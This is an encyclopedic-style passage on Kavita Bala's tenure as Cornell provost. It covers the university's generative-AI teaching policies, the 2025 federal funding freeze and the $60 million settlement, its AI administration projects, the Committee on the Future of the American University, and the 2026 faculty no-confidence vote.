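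Peter Katzenstein, a government professor who had taught at Cornell for fifty years, was more comfortable with the arrangement and regarded adapting to new technology as a natural part of what universities do. He and his teaching assistants set some assignments that called for original writing and others that had students work with a chatbot. He let the assistants use their own judgement in their discussion sections, and argued that assuming all students will cheat serves nobody well. Part of his method relied on chatbots not knowing about recent events, which is no longer much protection now that they can search the web. His colleague Matthew Evangelista objected to the whole exercise, resenting that Cornell had to spend resources coping with a commercial product the faculty had neither needed nor wanted.

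Students have a different problem because they take several courses at once, and asking a chatbot for an outline may be good practice in one class and a violation in the next. The committee wanted every instructor to state the rules explicitly. That makes honest mistakes less likely, but it does not help if an instructor says nothing. A single university-wide rule would be easier to remember but would suit many courses badly. A ban that makes sense in a first programming class could be pointless in a course where students need code only to draw a graph.

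Brown University has been considering the same question. In a letter introducing the *Generative AI in Teaching and Learning (GAITL) Committee Final Report and Recommendations* (2026), Brown's provost, Francis Doyle, said that a committee would draft a range of policy templates for instructors to adapt, and that Brown would discuss over the autumn whether it needed a university-wide baseline policy. Brown could do both, with the baseline applying wherever an instructor had not set a rule. That would be better for a student taking five courses than Cornell's 2023 advice.

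Cornell still leaves the choice to instructors. Its newer Core Principles for Generative AI in Education, written by a working group of faculty, staff and students, keep faculty judgement at the centre of the classroom and call for the university to respond to students' actual needs and uses. The Cornell Daily Sun's *Cornell Launches AI Critical Literacy Program for All First-Year Undergraduate Students* (2026) reports that Cornell has also created a two-hour online course, which all first-year undergraduates must take at the start of the autumn term. The course covers how AI works, its ethics and its effect on education, and helps students write a policy for their own use of AI. Cornell says that students in the pilot made measurable gains in AI literacy, but the article gives no figures.

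The 2023 guidance was mainly advice to instructors, so the course fills a gap by teaching students to judge whether AI is helping them learn. The course cannot cover what a particular professor allows.

Cornell has also softened the consequences of a first, minor violation of its academic integrity code, whether or not it involves AI. Under a pilot called Accepting Responsibility, a student who confused one course's AI rules with another's, for example, could attend a workshop instead of receiving a recorded violation, if the professor agreed. Michael Clarkson, a computer science professor, told the Faculty Senate in March 2026 that Cornell's existing approach was more punitive than that of many other universities, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Kotlikoff, Bala Update Faculty Senate on Resilient Cornell, Student Code of Conduct* (2026). By September the programme had become university-wide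 policy, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Accepting Responsibility Program Entered Into Revised Code of Academic Integrity* (2026).

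## Provost of Cornell since January 2025

On 25 September 2024 Cornell announced that Bala would be its 17th provost, for a five-year term starting on 1 January 2025. Some reports mistakenly give the starting year as 2024. Thorsten Joachims, a professor of computer science and information science who is now vice provost for AI strategy, followed her at Bowers as interim dean.

### The federal funding freeze

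In spring 2025, the Trump administration froze much of Cornell's federal research money while it investigated alleged civil rights violations at the university. By May, Cornell had received about 120 stop-work orders, which halt projects the government has already agreed to fund. In an October interview with The Cornell Daily Sun, *Kotlikoff, Bala Discuss Federal Funding, Student Detainments, AI Use* (2025), Bala said the stop-work orders and terminated grants amounted to about $250 million. Michael Kotlikoff, Cornell's president, said the government owed roughly another $80 million for work Cornell had already paid for on grants that had not been stopped.

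Much of Bala's part in this was internal. Her office ran a Provost's Research Resiliency Fund for researchers whose grants the government had terminated. It replaced a small part of the lost money while they looked for another source. When a stop-work order cut off a graduate student's research pay, the student's college, department or supervisor found a teaching post or discretionary money instead. Bala had no total for this support, so it is unclear how much of the loss it covered.

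Harvard had sued over its own freeze and won in a federal district court. Kotlikoff told the Sun that Cornell's legal position was different because the government had never sent it a letter giving reasons. Harvard had been able to base a free speech case on its letter. Cornell's advisers thought its most likely remedy was through the Court of Claims, which could restore the money only at the end of a long case.

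Bala said that every unit of Cornell had taken budget cuts, and she named financial aid, employee benefits and changes in government funding as causes. The College of Arts and Sciences lost about $11 million, or 2.4% of its budget.

Resilient Cornell is the longer-term plan to cut costs by changing how the university runs. Bala chairs its steering committee, which covers workforce design, according to 607NewsNow's *Cornell forms 2 committees as part of ‘Resilient Cornell’ plan*. In March 2026 she told the Faculty Senate, which represents professors, that Cornell had hired a chief procurement officer to reduce outside spending, set up a committee to limit growth in the number of employees, and designed a voluntary retirement programme, according to The Cornell Daily Sun. The university was also working on restructuring its IT and communications staff. The hiring limits applied to staff and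 administrators, but not to academic posts.

### The settlement, and research for farmers

Cornell and the government settled on 7 November 2025. *Cornell University to pay $60M in deal with Trump administration* (Binkley, 2025) reported that the government would restore more than $250 million and end its investigations. In return, Cornell would pay the government $30 million and spend another $30 million on research to help American farmers, both over three years. It also had to hand over detailed admissions data and use a Justice Department memo against diversity programmes as a training resource. Cornell's president must certify compliance every quarter until the agreement ends in December 2028. The *Cornell settlement agreement* requires this certification to be made under penalty of perjury.

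The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) calls the $30 million payment a penalty, whereas Kotlikoff said that Cornell had admitted no wrongdoing. He also said it had agreed to obey civil rights law, but not interpretations of it that no court had ruled on. Some Cornell professors were unconvinced. The Cornell Daily Sun's *‘Extortion Dressed Up In The Language of Contracts’* (2025) takes its headline from David Bateman, a government professor, who argued that Cornell was paying the Trump administration to stop breaking the law. Sandra Babcock, a law professor, pointed out that the government could still bring new allegations and ask for more money.

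In March 2026 Kotlikoff told the Faculty Senate that the government had restored all of Cornell's research funding. But Itai Cohen, a physicist, said that new federal money was arriving "at a trickle" and that faculty were winning fewer grants than before. He warned that laboratories might have nothing left to build on if this continued until the end of the administration. Bala replied that a committee she had set up was working on how to make research more resilient.

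As provost, Bala controls the award of the settlement's farm research money, $10 million a year, through a "fair and competitive process", according to The Cornell Review's *Cornell Reaches Settlement With Trump Administration to Restore Federal Research Funding*. The projects must lower farmers' costs and make farms more efficient. The agreement mentions AI, robotics and digital agriculture (using technology and data, such as records of past harvests, to run a farm).

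In 2026 Bala launched the Cornell Future of American Agriculture Initiative, which funds Cornell research with practical benefits for farmers, according to Concordia. The initiative very probably follows from the settlement, although Concordia does not mention the agreement. It has the same purpose as the settlement money, and it started when Cornell needed a way to distribute that money and Bala was responsible for doing so.

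Cornell and Bateman disagree about how freely the university chose this spending. Cornell says it chose the investment itself and alone decides where the money goes. Bateman objected that the administration was forcing Cornell to spend its own money on the government's priorities, when the Constitution leaves federal spending priorities to Congress. Both accounts can be partly right. Cornell was already strong in this kind of research and may well have proposed the clause, as Bateman suspected, but any such proposal would have come while the government was withholding $250 million.

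Julio Giordano, who studies technology in dairy farming, hoped the money would improve Cornell's existing infrastructure for digital agriculture, he said in The Cornell Daily Sun's *Digital Agriculture at Cornell a Possible Component of $30 Million* (2026). Work that might qualify includes projects like one at Cornell's farm research campus in Geneva, New York, where engineers are developing robots to collect large numbers of observations of how grapevines with different genes cope with infection. Breeders want this information so they can produce vines that resist disease.

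Benjamin Houlton, dean of the agriculture college, will leave to become provost of the University of Virginia on 1 July 2027, and Cornell will search nationally for his successor, according to *Cornell agriculture dean Benjamin Houlton named University of Virginia provost* (2026). His move comes little more than halfway through the settlement's three years.

### Bala's views on AI in the university

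In the October 2025 interview Bala described the Cornell AI Initiative as having three pillars: research, education and administration.

Bala distinguishes research for AI, which develops the technology itself, from research with AI, which uses it to make discoveries in other fields. She thinks research for AI needs lawyers, policy specialists, designers, sociologists, philosophers and ethicists, as well as computer scientists, to help work out how it progresses. For example, a hospital that wants to train a model on patients' records has to know what the patients agreed to, which it cannot learn by improving the algorithm. Her examples of research with AI were work on sustainability, physics and new materials. DiSciPLE, the 2025 method for finding scientific programs that people can read, is also research with AI.

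Bala wants everyone at Cornell to be AI literate, by which she means knowing how to use the tools and understanding what makes their use ethical and socially responsible. She thinks students have taken up the technology readily, so she also stresses training for staff and faculty. Steve Jackson, the vice provost for academic innovation, leads this work. His team runs workshops and gives grants to instructors who want to teach with AI, including historians and textile designers.

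Bala acknowledged that using AI tools may conflict with the critical thinking Cornell wants students to develop, a concern she shares with the 2023 committee on generative AI that she co-chaired. She treated it as a matter of designing good policies and helping instructors run their courses, and did not propose a general limit on AI. One of her examples suggests a way to reduce the conflict. An instructor had students use AI for Socratic dialogue, in which the teacher asks questions instead of supplying answers. If a chatbot asks what a student means by justice and then raises a difficult case, the student still has to work out the answer.

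The motto for this work is "AI on tap, not AI on top", which Bala credits to the colleagues working on education. It adapts an old saying about the role of experts in government. Bala takes it to mean that AI should serve the university's goals in all three pillars. The principle is hard to disagree with, but it leaves open who decides when AI is serving those goals.

Administration is the pillar most closely tied to the budget. In October 2025 Cornell's AI innovation lab was working with teams across the university on between 30 and 60 projects to improve routine tasks with generative AI. Bala said the aim was for staff to spend minutes a day on work that had taken hours, and she called this an important part of restructuring the university. She did not give measured results. She also did not say whether the time saved would go into other work or allow Cornell to employ fewer people, which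 matters to staff because the university is also limiting its headcount.

In May 2026 Cornell announced a three-year, $1.25 million gift from James and Rebecca Morgan to extend this work. *Cornell launches AI fellows initiative backed by $1.25 million donor gift* reports that the university plans to recruit six to eight early-career fellows a year. They will spend one to three years moving between projects that use AI in the university's administration. The first year is for planning, recruitment and building a "sandbox", a protected setting where staff and students can try new AI tools. Joachims and Bala oversee the programme.

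Ayham Boucher, one of the programme's three leaders, argued that practical work is the best training because it teaches people where AI succeeds and fails in their own field. The gift is about $417,000 a year, so the programme is small for a university of Cornell's size. Its leaders will spend part of the second and third years planning how to sustain it.

Bala does not appear to have spoken publicly about catastrophic risks from AI or about AI regulation.

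### The Committee on the Future of the American University

In autumn 2025 Bala set up a committee of 18 professors to consider what Cornell should become over the long term. She said American universities faced a loss of public trust, the breakdown of their long-standing relationship with the federal government, and rapid technological change. She asked the committee to engage with "both supporters and skeptics", according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Cornell Forms ‘Committee on the Future of the American University’* (2025). In the October interview she called the committee a think tank and spoke of planning for the next 50 years.

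One of the committee's original questions was how undergraduate education could embrace the changes AI brings while keeping its commitment to reading, writing, dialogue and critical thought. The committee opened its series of public events with a debate on whether AI does more harm than good in higher education. The committee recounts in The Cornell Daily Sun's *Join Us in Imagining the Future of Higher Education* (2025) that some students valued having a tutor available at any hour, while others objected to letting a machine think for them.

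At the March 2026 Faculty Senate meeting, Gilly Leshed, an information science professor, raised the concern that most of the committee's members had tenure, which protects them from many of the changes they might recommend. Bala answered that the subcommittees included people from the wider community, and that she was thinking about who should take part in the follow-up work. In April the committee released preliminary documents and used the column *Seeking Feedback on Our Future* (2026) to ask people at Cornell where they agreed and disagreed.

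The final report, published on 22 September 2026, is 238 pages long and makes nearly 70 recommendations. A 17-page vision statement accompanies it. *The Future of the American University, According to Cornell Faculty* (Knott, 2026) describes proposals to create a task force on a new way of charging tuition, reconsider the doctoral dissertation, and possibly offer a subscription for lifelong learners. The committee also wants a permanent forum to continue its work. The committee considers the conflict with the federal government a symptom of problems that built up over decades, so it thinks universities should not expect to wait it out.

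The committee defines the university's purpose as cultivating sound judgement through "human-centered" learning. It recommends "reclaiming" both the use and non-use of technology as an institutional decision. This is compatible with Bala's motto, since both reject the idea that a university must use AI wherever it can, but the committee puts more emphasis on the option of not using it. Bala helped appoint the committee, but the recommendations are its own, and she may not agree with all of them.

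It is unclear how an institutional decision would fit with Cornell's practice of letting instructors set their own AI rules. The committee may mean that the university should choose deliberately instead of accepting whatever technology companies offer, which could leave instructors their freedom. They would lose some of it if the committee means that the university should decide for everyone.

In *What the Cornell Report Gets Right About the Purpose of the University*, Storey and Storey (2026) praise the report's emphasis on judgement. They compare it with Yale's mission statement, which had just been shortened to creating, disseminating and preserving knowledge. They argue that books and websites can already preserve and spread knowledge, and that AI now seems able to create it, citing among other examples OpenAI's solution, published that month, to a Millennium Prize problem, one of the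 most famous open problems in mathematics. In their view, AI is a growing competitor to a university that defines itself by its output of knowledge, but not to one that aims to develop people's judgement, because only people can exercise judgement.

They also argue that the country suffers from leaders who are clever but have poor judgment, including AI entrepreneurs who rush to build a technology they themselves believe could be disastrous. They welcome the committee's proposal for an "academic civics" to prepare professors to help govern the university, since professors' hiring decisions shape what it teaches for decades.

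The claim that only people can exercise judgement is the weakest part of this case. People already ask AI systems to weigh evidence and recommend a course of action, which looks much like judgement from the outside. The committee's aim does not depend on the claim, because a doctor or judge who gets advice from a machine still needs good judgement to decide whether to follow it and to answer for the result. Measuring success is a more practical difficulty. Cornell can count publications and graduates, but it would struggle to show a sceptical public that its students judge better than they did when they arrived.

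### The Faculty Senate and the no-confidence vote

The Faculty Senate has voted twice on resolutions against Cornell's central administration during Bala's time as provost. The 2025 resolution concerned Eric Cheyfitz, a professor whom Cornell's civil rights office had found in violation of federal anti-discrimination law. A Senate committee ruled unanimously in his favour, but Bala overturned the ruling and reinvestigated the case, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Faculty Senate Resolution Condemning Disciplinary Process of Eric Cheyfitz’s Case* (2025). The investigation ended when Cheyfitz retired that October. A resolution to censure the administration over its handling of the case had about 200 co-sponsors but failed to pass.

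In September 2026 a former student sued Cornell and seven former fraternity members, saying that she was drugged and raped at a fraternity house in October 2024 and that Cornell mishandled its response. The men deny her allegations. On 6 November the Senate announced that it had passed a resolution of no confidence in the central administration's ability to deal with sexual assault, by 75 votes to 50, with five abstentions and five senators not voting. The resolution is not binding and does not call for anyone to resign, although Cornell's chapter of the American Association of University Professors did call for Kotlikoff and other administrators to go, as *Cornell faculty votes no confidence over sexual assault response; trustees back Kotlikoff* (2026) reports.

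Opponents of the resolution argued that the faculty did not know enough to judge how Cornell had handled the allegations, according to Parry (2026) in *Cornell Approves No-Confidence Vote Amid Sexual Assault Controversy*. Some wanted to wait for an independent review by Sally Yates, a former US deputy attorney general whom Cornell had hired. Anne Smalling, chair of the board of trustees, replied that the vote reflected "deep anger" on campus, but that Kotlikoff and his administration were the right people to address the problem. She pointed to plans for more civil rights staff, victim advocates and in-person prevention training.

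The vote covers Bala's office in a general sense because the provost is part of the central administration. But *Cornell faculty vote 'no confidence' in university leadership*, an Associated Press report published by KSL, describes criticism mainly of Kotlikoff and does not mention Bala. She was still dean of Bowers at the time of the alleged assault.

Bala's documented role in Cornell's response to sexual assault is through the Presidential Task Force on Campus Sexual Assault, which she and Kotlikoff had set up by October 2025, almost a year before the lawsuit. She told the Sun that month that Cornell's rates of sexual assault were no different from the national average, but that universities should act anyway, with an emphasis on prevention. She hoped to have the task force's report by the end of the term and to start carrying out its recommendations in the next. The task force later recommended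 clearer information about where to get support and report an assault, and new courses and other programmes on sex and sexual health, according to Cornell Chronicle's *Sexual assault task force report aims to change campus culture, climate*.
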